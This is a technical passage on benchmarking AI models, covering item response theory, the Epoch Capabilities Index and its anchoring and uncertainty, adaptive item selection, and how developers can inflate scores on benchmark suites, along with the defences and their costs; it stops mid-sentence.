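Schools face the same problem when students sit different exams. Item response theory, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces to educational testing, deals with it by measuring the questions as well as the students. In a common version, each test-taker has an ability θ, and each item has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability p of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

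A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the item's discrimination parameter, a, is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model two units above has an 88% chance. If a is 2, a model only one unit above has an 88% chance, so the item separates models of similar ability more sharply.

The formula also makes the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal to a(θ − b). If models with abilities θ₁ and θ₂ answer the same item, the difference between their log odds is a(θ₁ − θ₂), because the difficulty b cancels out. A hard exam and an easy exam can therefore measure the same gap between two models, unless either exam is so hard or so easy that the answers carry almost no information.

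For multiple-choice items, a third parameter, the guessing rate c, raises the probability of a correct answer from p to c + (1 − c)p, so it never falls below c. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sets c to 1/k for an item with k options and to zero for a free-form answer.

These quantities are all unknown at first, so a computer estimates them together from the models' right and wrong answers. An evaluator can then hold the item values fixed and estimate a new model's ability from any selection of items. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* does this for models from successive half-years. It uses the three most capable models of the previous half-year to decide which items are saturated, and measures every model on the rest. Because the item values stay the same, all the estimates within a subject are on one scale.

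An item's difficulty affects how models compare when they answered different items, as they did here. When two models answer the same items under the two-parameter formula, their estimated abilities depend only on the sum of the discriminations of the items each got right, so a hard item counts no more than an easy one with the same discrimination. The common description of the method as giving more credit for hard questions is therefore only partly right.

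### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the same formula to whole benchmarks, because many benchmarks publish only a total score and not the result on each item. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

The scores of F, G and H fit this formula if the three benchmarks have difficulties of 130, 145 and 160 and a slope of 0.1. The models' capabilities are then 145, 150 and 155, which restores the correct order.

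Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| Capability | Expected score, WeirdML | Expected score, ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a model's capability from 140 to 150 adds 20 percentage points to its expected score on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. The same improvement would therefore count more than twice as much on ARC-AGI in a plain average of the two. To go from an expected score of 20% to 80%, a model must gain 2 ln 4 / a points of capability, where a is the benchmark's slope. This is about 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI.

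Benchmarks whose scores rise steeply with capability are more sensitive to differences between models, but they saturate sooner. As capability increases from 170 to 180, the expected score rises by about 6 points on WeirdML and by half a point on ARC-AGI.

Noise also affects how precisely a score measures a model's capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* develops this point by treating each benchmark as an instrument with its own range. Suppose scores on both benchmarks scatter by 5 percentage points around the curve when the expected score is 50%. At that level, a model's ARC-AGI score gives its capability to within about 1 point on the capability scale, and its WeirdML score to within 2.5. If the model scores 97% on ARC-AGI, the error grows to almost 3 points because the curve is so flat there, even though scores scatter less near the maximum.

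### The data and the fit

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. An older page, *Overview*, gives the number of benchmarks as 41. Epoch runs 13 of the 59 itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' own reports for 14.

Before fitting, Epoch rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero. It also corrects for known faults in the answer keys. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of its easier problems, so a model could legitimately score at most 57%, and Epoch adjusts a raw score of 40% to 70%.

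Many models have several scores on the same benchmark, from different hosts or different limits on how long the model may reason. Epoch keeps the highest score on each benchmark, as long as the versions share a name and a release date. Earlier data gave each setting its own value, such as 141.96 for GPT-5 mini at medium effort. The current value reflects the best scores anyone has obtained from a model, and perhaps no single configuration achieves all of them.

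The rule also favours models that evaluators have tested often. If four settings are equally good and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. In the middle of WeirdML's range, that error corresponds to about 1.5 points of capability.

The fit is Bayesian. It starts with a wide range of possible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, and weights each combination by how well it explains the scores. This produces a set of plausible capability values for each model, and Epoch publishes their mean and a 90% interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The fit uses only the scores as data, so a model's release date, training cost and developer don't affect its estimate.

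To describe how scores scatter around the curve, Epoch uses a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. For an expected score μ, the standard deviation is

2σ √(μ(1 − μ))

where σ is the benchmark's noise level. The standard deviation equals σ when the expected score is 50% and falls to 0.6σ at 90%. Epoch estimates σ separately for each benchmark, so results on an erratic benchmark move the capabilities less than results on a steady one.

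Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its rescaled scores lie between 10% and 90%. Scores outside that range give little information about a model's exact level, but Epoch AI still uses them for models that qualify. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a looser rule that requires only four scores.

### Two models without error bars

The formula depends on C and D only through their difference, so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes also leaves them unchanged. The scale's starting point and unit size therefore have to be chosen. Epoch fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and places every other model relative to them.

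The two anchor models therefore have no uncertainty on the published scale, and their measurement error shows up in the other models' intervals instead. Here are some values from Epoch AI's analysis of September 2026 data, which took its intervals from 500 resampled versions of the index rather than from the Bayesian fit.

| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 | 17.8 |
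| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | none | – |
| o3 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | none | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 6.4 |

Suppose the fit overestimates GPT-5 by the equivalent of one point. Fixing GPT-5 at 150 then compresses the whole scale by a factor of 20/21. A model that should be at 140 drops by half a point, and one that should be at 162.5 drops by 1.5 points. Early models have even wider uncertainty intervals because there is little data on them.

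An error in the anchors shifts the scores of models far from them in the same direction, so overlapping intervals can make two such models look harder to separate than they are. For example, the intervals for Claude Fable 5 (162.5) and Claude Opus 5 (161.6) almost coincide. To judge which is ahead, one would count how often Fable 5 scores higher across the resampled versions.

### What the Rosetta Stone paper found

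The paper behind the index used a simpler fit, which minimised the squared errors and took a few seconds. The data contained 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score.

Ho and colleagues first checked how well a single capability estimate per model could reproduce the benchmark scores. In cross-validation, it accounted for about 86% of the variation in scores left out of the fit. Some benchmarks fitted poorly. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, so part of the remaining error reflects real specialisation.

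For an outside comparison, they used time horizons from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. The capability scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. This is useful evidence, but any two measures of progress tend to correlate because newer models score higher on almost everything. Epoch has since added METR's time horizons to the index, so they are no longer an independent check.

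The estimated pace of progress did not depend much on which benchmarks were included. Among models that set a record when they came out, capability rose by 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale. GPT-4 scored 1.60 on that scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Dropping random sets of benchmarks gave a median of 0.54, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Adding models from before 2023 lowered the estimate to 0.42.

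On that longer series, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the later jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual, or that the sparse early data produced a bad estimate, but their results don't show which explanation is right.

They also used the scale to estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The estimate depends on how capability grows with computing power within a family of models, and estimates across three families ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold.

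The order of models on the scale is more reliable than the distances between them, because the distances depend on the assumed curve. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. But a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fitted the scores as well as the S-curve did. Under the S-curve, a rise from 88% to 94% represents about three times as much gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 56%, whereas under the straight line the two gains are equal.

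### Detecting an acceleration

A long series of comparable scores could reveal whether AI progress is speeding up. Ho and colleagues tested this by simulating models and benchmarks with known values. In some simulations, capability began to grow twice as fast in 2027 while benchmark difficulty kept rising at the old rate. Each simulated model took a random quarter of the benchmarks.

The detector fits two straight lines to the capabilities of record-setting models, chooses the date where the lines meet, and reports an acceleration if the second line is steep enough relative to the first. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half its baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

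The detector also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, and in up to 54% under some conditions. At the 38% rate, if the detector never missed a real acceleration and the chance of one was 50%, an alarm would be right 72% of the time. If the chance was only 10%, an alarm would be right 23% of the time. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

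On real data, the detector placed a break in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase is just under the threshold of 2. In METR's time-horizon data, the doubling time had similarly fallen from seven months to four.

Epoch AI later found a clearer difference. Since September 2024, the record score among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, has risen by 14 points a year. Among earlier and non-reasoning models, it rose by 6 points a year. These trends are based on 13 and 10 record-setting models, respectively. The two analyses share many models and benchmarks, so the later one adds less evidence than an independent measure would.

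### Why scores are missing

A fitted scale can correct for the difficulty of the tests a model took, but not for missing scores if their absence depends on what the scores would have been.

If evaluators run hard benchmarks only on strong models, the missing scores do little harm, since the formula already accounts for capability. Choosing benchmarks to match a model's speciality does more harm. If a company builds a model for programming and everyone tests it mainly on programming, its strength in that subject will inflate the estimate of its general capability. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive low scores, but selective testing can also make their scores too high.

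Developers can also withhold bad results. If a developer runs eight benchmarks and publishes only the four on which its model most exceeds expectations, those scores will be too high by about 0.73 standard deviations on average. With a standard deviation of 5 points in benchmark scores and a slope of 0.1, this raises the model's estimated capability by about 1.5 index points, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring models.

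Epoch AI accepts that developers may cherry-pick the results they report, so it also includes its own tests and independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad. This works better for recent models than for early ones, because most of the 14 benchmarks that rely on developers' reports are old, such as GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU, and mainly affect the lower part of the scale. Independent evaluators also have to choose which models to test, and Epoch AI acknowledges selection bias in its analysis of how benchmarks correlate.

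Ho and colleagues looked for signs of selective reporting or deliberate optimisation in benchmarks from 2024 onwards. They compared nine benchmarks for which at least one major developer had published a result with ten for which none had. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to less than three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced a similar gap, so the difference wasn't statistically significant. But with only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

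### Different settings and moving scores

Scaffolds and prompts can change a score by several points, and they vary among the outside leaderboards that supply most of the index's benchmarks. If a leaderboard uses a weak scaffold for every model, the fit can estimate a higher difficulty for its benchmark with little loss of accuracy. If it uses a good scaffold for some models and a poor one for others, the difference affects the models' estimated capabilities. Keeping each model's highest score removes some accidental failures, but only for models tested more than once. Epoch AI lists tools for running models under the same conditions as future work.

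Epoch AI fits all the data together, so every new result can change every old score. Adding a benchmark such as EBR-bench, a complex board game that *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced in July, can shift an older model's estimate even if nobody has retested it. Epoch AI describes such shifts as slight.

One can check this by converting the paper's 2025 values to the index's scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150, and comparing the results with the September 2026 values.

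| Model | 2025 paper, converted | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 141.4 | 141.5 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 139.8 | 141.8 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.0 | 126.2 |

The paper lists 15 notable models besides the anchors. Their values moved by an average of 0.9 points, and none moved by more than 2.3. These shifts support Epoch's description, but they took o3-mini from first to last among the top four models in the table. Some of the movement may come from the change in how Epoch handles settings rather than from new data.

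An index value therefore needs a date. Still, refitting has an advantage over the numbered versions of the Artificial Analysis index because it keeps old and new models on one scale without rerunning the old ones.

### Few links between old and new

Models that took different benchmarks can be placed on one scale only if some models have taken both old and new benchmarks. In the invented example, suppose nobody had run the medium benchmark, so that G was the only link between F and H. Now suppose a formatting fault lowers G's score on the hard benchmark from 27 to 17. G's estimated capability stays close to 150 if the fit includes plenty of other evidence about G, but the hard benchmark's estimated difficulty rises from 160 to 166. H's score of 38 then implies a capability of 161 instead of 155. Every other model tested only on the hard benchmark would also rise by 6 points.

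Such faults partly cancel when there are many linking models, but when there are few, they shift a whole generation of models, and the error accumulates over several generations. Ho and colleagues dropped models with three or fewer scores for this reason and found more outliers when they relaxed the rule. The index also leaves out models released before 2023, and its older benchmarks help connect the early models to one another.

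Difficulty is harder to estimate for the newest benchmarks. When almost every model scores near zero, the fit can't establish whether a benchmark is slightly or vastly beyond them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. The estimates improve only when better models arrive.

Fitting the scale to different benchmarks produces different links and different values. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, describes how Anthropic combined internal and public benchmarks to assess Claude Mythos Preview. Values from such a fit aren't interchangeable with Epoch's, even if the anchors are the same.

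Because the fit uses total scores, splitting a benchmark in two roughly doubles its influence, as in an equally weighted average. A fit to individual items would avoid this but would have to leave out every benchmark that doesn't release them.

### Choosing items to suit the model

When evaluators have results for individual questions, they can use item response theory to choose which questions to ask as well as to score the answers. Hofmann and colleagues do this in Fluid Benchmarking, a method that resembles computerised exams in which a correct answer leads to a harder question.

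The method chooses items by their Fisher information, which measures how much an answer will narrow down the estimate of a model's ability. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the information is

a²p(1 − p)

An item provides the most information about a model when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. With a discrimination of 1, such an item has an information of 0.25. An item whose difficulty is three units below the model's ability has an information of 0.045, so it takes between five and six of these to provide as much. Doubling the discrimination of a well-matched item quadruples its information.

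Each test starts with the same item. The program then estimates the model's ability, gives it the most informative item remaining, and repeats these steps until it has given a set number of items. Hofmann and colleagues obtained the items' difficulties and discriminations from the results of 102 language models on the six benchmarks of the first Open LLM Leaderboard.

The method was tested on training checkpoints of six other models. Variance was measured by adding up the sizes of all the rises and falls between successive checkpoints and dividing the total by the net change from first to last, so a smoothly rising score gives a value close to 1. The table separates the effect of measuring ability instead of accuracy from the effect of choosing the items.

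| Items per benchmark | Random items, accuracy | Random items, ability | Chosen items, ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Most of the reduction in variance comes from choosing the items. With 500 random items, measuring ability slightly increased the variance. Madaan and colleagues had earlier criticised methods based on item response theory for increasing variance, and Hofmann and colleagues confirm the increase for two such methods, both of which give every model the same items.

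Measuring ability helped more in predicting a model's rank on a second benchmark of the same skill. With 100 random items, it cut the average error from 16.9 places to 10.6. Choosing the items instead of drawing them at random reduced the error only a little further, to 8.7.

Choosing informative items also filters out many items with wrong answer keys. Strong models lose marks on a mislabelled item at least as often as weak ones, so its discrimination is low and the program rarely selects it. In tests of 100 MMLU questions, random selection included an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.01 for Fluid Benchmarking.

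The number of items can also vary between tests. In one training run, Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test when the estimate was precise enough to separate neighbouring models on the leaderboard. The tests took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies similar methods to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items and 192 models. About ten well-chosen items per model were enough to estimate the full score on several of the benchmarks, which cut the cost of running them by 97% to 99%.

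Fluid Benchmarking puts each of its six benchmarks on a separate scale. Hofmann and colleagues fitted them separately because fitting one ability across all six gave worse results, as did fitting several abilities at once. The method also depends on keeping the item values up to date. The fit assigns the same maximum difficulty to every item that none of the 102 original models solved. A stronger model will quickly reach those items, and the method can't rank them by difficulty until evaluators add results from newer models and fit the values again.

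## Whether a suite is harder to game than a single benchmark

Averages and fitted scales both depend on benchmark scores, which a developer can raise without making a model more capable. It can train the model on leaked answers or on questions in the same format, or test many versions and publish only the best result. The argument for pooling is that inflating one benchmark's score changes only a small part of the total.

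### How far a false gain carries

If a developer inflates a model's score by g points on m of K equally weighted benchmarks, the mean rises by mg/K. Inflating one of twenty scores by 10 points therefore raises the mean by half a point. But if all twenty benchmarks use the same format, such as multiple choice, and training on that format adds 10 points to each score, the mean also rises by 10.

For comparison, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol at 57 in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra was second overall at about 62. These gaps are all larger than half a point, but the published totals are rounded, so Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points behind Gemini 4 Carbon.

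The index also has nine evaluations instead of twenty. FrontierCode 2.0 has 15% of the weight, so inflating Opus 5.5's score on it by ten points would add 1.5 points to the model's index score, enough to put it ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on the published figures. Inflating a model's scores on all nine evaluations by ten points would add ten points to its index score, twice the gap between GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra.

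More than one benchmark in a suite can also leak. Hugging Face's first leaderboard averaged six benchmarks, two of which leaked. If the leaks had inflated a model's score by ten points on each, its average would have risen by 3.3 points.

### Practising for the test

A developer can raise its scores across a whole suite without cheating. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" to mean training a model on data that resembles a benchmark's tasks. They don't regard this as malpractice, unlike training on the test items themselves, but they argue that it can make one model family look better than another.

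One remedy is to give every model the same practice before testing. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, did this with 61 open models and 24 benchmarks that come with separate training questions. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of each model on the training questions and then tested it on the test questions, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models in total.

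The average Kendall correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52 without the extra training and 0.76 with it, so two benchmarks disagreed, on average, on about 12% of model pairs instead of 24%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The correlation between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, had agreed least with the other benchmarks, and its average correlation with them rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

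These results suggest that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from unequal preparation. This somewhat favours pooling, because averaging reduces an advantage that differs from one benchmark to the next. But the experiment can't show how much preparation the benchmarks have in common, because a shared advantage also makes benchmarks agree.

The choice of models and benchmarks may also have raised the agreement. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so size alone could determine the outcome of many comparisons once preparation was equal. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks that behaved oddly during fine-tuning, for example because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. One result suggests that fine-tuning doesn't fully explain the agreement. For models without instruction training, the ability to predict ordinary text before fine-tuning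 correlated with the later benchmark rankings at 0.78 on average.

Giving every model the same training before a test measures how good each can become at the task, which matters to a company that plans to adapt a model. Someone who will use the model as it is needs the ordinary score. Equal training doesn't erase test answers that a model has already memorised. It also requires training data, which many newer benchmarks lack, and permission to fine-tune, which some commercial developers don't readily give.

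*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses reinforcement learning at test time, which removes the need for training data. This method brought the model rankings from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, much closer together, and it barely changed the rankings from two benchmarks that already agreed.

### Bribing the voters

The number of benchmarks a developer has to corrupt to top a suite depends on the rule that combines them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats each dataset as a voter that ranks the models, and training a model on a dataset as bribing that voter to put the model first. It assumes that the effort needed for each dataset is fixed, however far the model climbs, and that the other models keep their order. It then looks for the set of datasets that takes the least total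 effort to corrupt while putting the model at the top of the combined ranking.

They prove that this problem is NP-hard for win rate and the Borda count, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. This does little to prevent gaming in practice, because ordinary software found exact answers for the suites they studied. Their more useful measure is robustness, the smallest number of datasets a developer must train on to bring a given model to first place.

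Suppose a model averages 57 on twenty benchmarks and the leader averages 62, a total gap of 100 points. If the model scores 40 on one benchmark and 60 on another, raising both scores to 100 would close the gap.

Ranking models by win rate limits how much a developer can gain by gaming one benchmark, because a perfect score counts no more than a narrow first place. Suppose the developer's model ranks fifth on each of the twenty benchmarks and the leader ranks second on each. Moving the model to first place on one benchmark gains it four wins and takes one from the leader. The leader is 60 wins ahead, so the developer has to game 12 benchmarks to catch up, instead of two.

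Gordienko and colleagues calculated robustness for 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects and for 4,507 models on BBH's 24 tasks. They assumed that training on a dataset always gives a perfect score on it. The first two numeric columns show how many datasets the median model would need.

| Rule | MMLU subjects needed | BBH tasks needed | Models that could lead BBH with five tasks or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
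| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) | 0.98% |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) | 0.33% |
| Win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) | 0.49% |

Win rate is the hardest rule to rig in favour of a typical model, but a typical model among the 4,507 is far from first place. The likelier threat is a strong model that needs only a little help to get there. The last column is a better guide to that threat, and pairwise majority does best on it. About 15 models could reach the top of BBH with five tasks or fewer under majority, compared with 22 under win rate and 44 under the mean.

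Counting datasets probably overstates a suite's protection against gaming. MMLU's 57 subjects come in one public release, so a developer who trains on that release gets all of them, and corrupting 45 subjects takes little more effort than corrupting 16. The measure is more informative for a suite of separately published benchmarks, but neither of these suites is of that kind. Assuming perfect scores, on the other hand, understates the protection, since leaked data often helps only partly and can make a model worse at other tasks.

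The analysis also keeps the list of models fixed, so it leaves out an easy way to manipulate win rate. In Zhang and Hardt's nine-task example, U's developer could have broken the tie with T by releasing the weaker model W, without training on any test data.

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that most models have no public figures on the overlap between their training data and the tests. Outsiders can't measure this overlap directly because they don't have the training data. Corruption might still be easier to detect when it affects many datasets.

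### Learning from the scores

Developers can game a benchmark even when its test items are hidden, because scores reveal information about the items. A developer who tries a thousand small changes and keeps those that raise the score will partly fit the model to the quirks of those particular items. The usual counterargument is that developers respond mainly to clear new records, which are rare and so reveal little.

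*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this reassurance weakens when a suite has many components and users may choose the weights. Suppose three models have these error rates on two benchmarks.

| Model | First benchmark | Second benchmark | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 50% |

If the models arrive in this order and the weights are equal, model 3 sets no record, so a leaderboard that reports only records reveals nothing about it. But model 3 takes the lead if users can put all the weight on the second benchmark, and its developer then learns that it has the best score so far on that benchmark. With more benchmarks, many more submissions can lead under some set of weights.

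Their main result is about how many test items an evaluator needs to report the best score accurately after k submissions, when each submission may depend on earlier results. With a fixed number of benchmarks, the number of items needed grows in proportion to log k. Once the number of benchmarks reaches a certain multiple of log k, the number of items needed grows in proportion to √k. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. The √k growth applies even if the leaderboard shows only the approximate winner and no scores.

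These are worst-case results for users who can combine benchmarks in any proportion. If users can only compare models on one benchmark at a time, the requirement reaches √k only when the number of benchmarks is roughly proportional to k, instead of log k. Publishing a separate ranking for each benchmark is therefore less risky, in theory, than letting users mix them freely.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four real suites. They took two models and built thousands of "routers", each using a random rule to choose which model answered each question. They kept the routers that got favourable feedback and combined them by majority vote into a final router, which had no ability that the two models lacked.

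In one version of the attack, the leaderboard showed a router's total score only if it was the highest so far. In the other, it showed the router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The table shows how often the final router came first on the questions used for feedback but not on held-out questions.

| Suite | Totals only | Task scores |
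|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, first version | 61.2% | 100% |

No final router came first on the held-out questions in any trial. The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than any company makes to a leaderboard that runs its own tests. A study of ordinary use, covering more than a hundred machine-learning competitions, found little severe overfitting, but most of those competitions had a single score to improve. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in normal development.

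The risk of gaming is greatest for public suites, because a developer can run a public benchmark in-house as often as it likes and see the result on every item and task. Adding more public benchmarks to a suite dilutes the effect of a leak from any one of them, but it also gives developers more scores to learn from.

### Choosing the best of many versions

Developers can also gain from luck. If a company tests several versions of a model and publishes only the highest score, that score will tend to be too high even if the versions are equally good.

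Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test models privately before choosing which to release. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. To measure the advantage of testing several versions, they submitted two identical copies of their own model Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

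LMArena, which runs the Arena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. They did overlap, but a developer who picks the higher of two noisy scores still gains from luck. If the margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 22 points above their average.

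More votes shrink this advantage. LMArena estimates it at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says it fades as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from simulations, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points for 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points for 20. LMArena fairly objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ.

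Neither party is neutral, since many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and LMArena is defending its own product. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated privilege of a few companies, while LMArena says it published its policy in March 2024 and any developer may take part. The programmer Simon Willison found LMArena's first reply disappointing because it didn't address the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide all but the best.

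LMArena has since promised to mark a model's score as provisional if its developer tested more than 10 models in parallel. The label stays until the released model has 2,000 fresh votes. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to limit parallel testing, for example to three versions at a time, and to publish every score permanently.

Pooling benchmarks reduces the score inflation that comes from picking the highest-scoring of many versions of a model. If a single benchmark has a standard error of 3 points, the highest scorer among 27 equally good versions would score about 6 points too high. On the average of twenty such benchmarks with independent noise, the excess would be only about 1.3 points.

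Combining benchmarks helps less when a developer trains for the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of Arena data and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the Arena. Its win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. Its MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. An average of the two scores would have risen by 12.9 points. In a suite of twenty benchmarks, the Arena-Hard gain would still raise the average by 1.3 points if the other scores stayed the same. LMArena notes that a language model judges Arena-Hard, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would respond.

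### Defences and their costs

Evaluators can keep the test items private. Artificial Analysis reports that 60% of its index has used private test sets or held-out answers since October 2026. Keeping them private makes it much harder to train on the answers, but outsiders can no longer check them. OpenAI's engineers found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the tasks.

Private test questions can still reach developers, because testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Singh and colleagues note that companies serving their own models on the Arena can collect every prompt those models receive. Even when questions stay private, models can overfit to their format. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which classes the Arena as a private evaluator, warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular there.

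A matched public sample makes private tests easier to check. Artificial Analysis released one for AA-Omniscience and adjusted it so that models perform about equally on the public and private questions. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones was probably trained on them.

Replacing the items regularly limits the value of any one leak, provided the new items have not appeared before. MixEval's refreshed versions all draw on the same public pool, and even live questions repeat. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the Arena prompts they received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. New items also interrupt comparisons over time. Artificial Analysis delayed changes to its index in 2026 to keep it stable through several major launches, then decided it couldn't wait until the next full version to make them.

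Independent runs stop developers from choosing favourable settings or reporting only their best benchmarks, but a model that has memorised the answers will still score well. Settings can matter far more than a leaked answer key. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the October index at low effort and 58 at maximum. The main cost of independent runs is money, and Artificial Analysis paid an average of $10.04 per task to run Opus 5.5 at maximum effort.

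Evaluators could also publish only the total at first and release the component scores when they retire that version of the suite. In the router attacks, hiding the task scores cut the average rate of false winners from 95% to 48%. On HELM Capabilities, reporting only improvements of more than half a point lowered the rate to 8.4% when task scores were hidden and 66.8% when they were published. Larger thresholds start to hide real progress, and the leading models are often only a point or two apart.

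If a suite's components were disclosed late, buyers would at first lack the information they need most. They couldn't see which benchmark put a model first or apply their own weights, and by the time the components came out, newer models might have replaced the ones they were comparing.

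## What a combined score measures and what it hides

A buyer who sees only the total has to assume that it measures something. The third premise of the argument for pooling is the same assumption, that the benchmarks in a suite share something worth measuring. Benchmark results do agree more than their subjects would suggest, but it is harder to establish what the benchmarks have in common and whether it predicts how models perform outside the tests.

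### What benchmarks have in common

Epoch AI found a median Spearman correlation of 0.73 between 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so changing the subject lowers the correlation only a little. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a median of 0.81 between ten benchmarks that cover models from both before and after July 2024. The weak pairs all involved GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and an older test of knowledge.

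Researchers often summarise such correlations with a principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Ruan and colleagues did this for language-model benchmarks in 2024, and later studies have done the same with other data. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. The figure is 79% in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) and 80% in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which compared 14 models on 950 metrics. When the data in that last study were shuffled, the figure fell to 9%. In human intelligence testing, the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

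These shares are mostly the pairwise correlations in another form. If every pair of p benchmarks has a correlation of r, the first component's share is

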